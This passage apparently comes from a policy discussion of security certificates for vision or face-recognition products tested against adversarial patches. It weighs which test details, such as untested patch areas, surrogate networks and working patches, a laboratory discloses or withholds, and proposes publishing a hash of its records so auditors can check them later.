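Almost every item on the certificate could help an attacker a little. The patch areas show where nobody has tested, and the names of surrogates that produced a working patch would nearly tell an attacker how to make one. Even knowing whether the product's network was trained to resist attacks would help, because *RobustBlack* found that this determines which kind of surrogate works better.

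Keeping gaps in the testing secret hurts buyers more than attackers. An attacker can compute patches on public networks and often try them on a purchased copy of the product. Few buyers could do the same, so they depend on the certificate. If the laboratory and the vendor don't disclose that nobody tested patches over the mouth, an office manager won't know to ask visitors to take off their face masks at the door.

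The laboratory should give the working patches, the code that produced them, and the exact surrogates only to the certification body until the test is retired. Buyers don't need them to judge a product, but an attacker could use them immediately, and a vendor could train its next version on them, as can happen with leaked test suites. A vendor whose product fails will need some working patches to fix it, so the laboratory should compute new ones for the retest.

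Withholding these details makes the laboratory's work harder to check. The laboratory could partly offset this by publishing a cryptographic hash of its full records when it issues the certificate. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the records, so an auditor could later confirm which surrogates and patches the laboratory had used.
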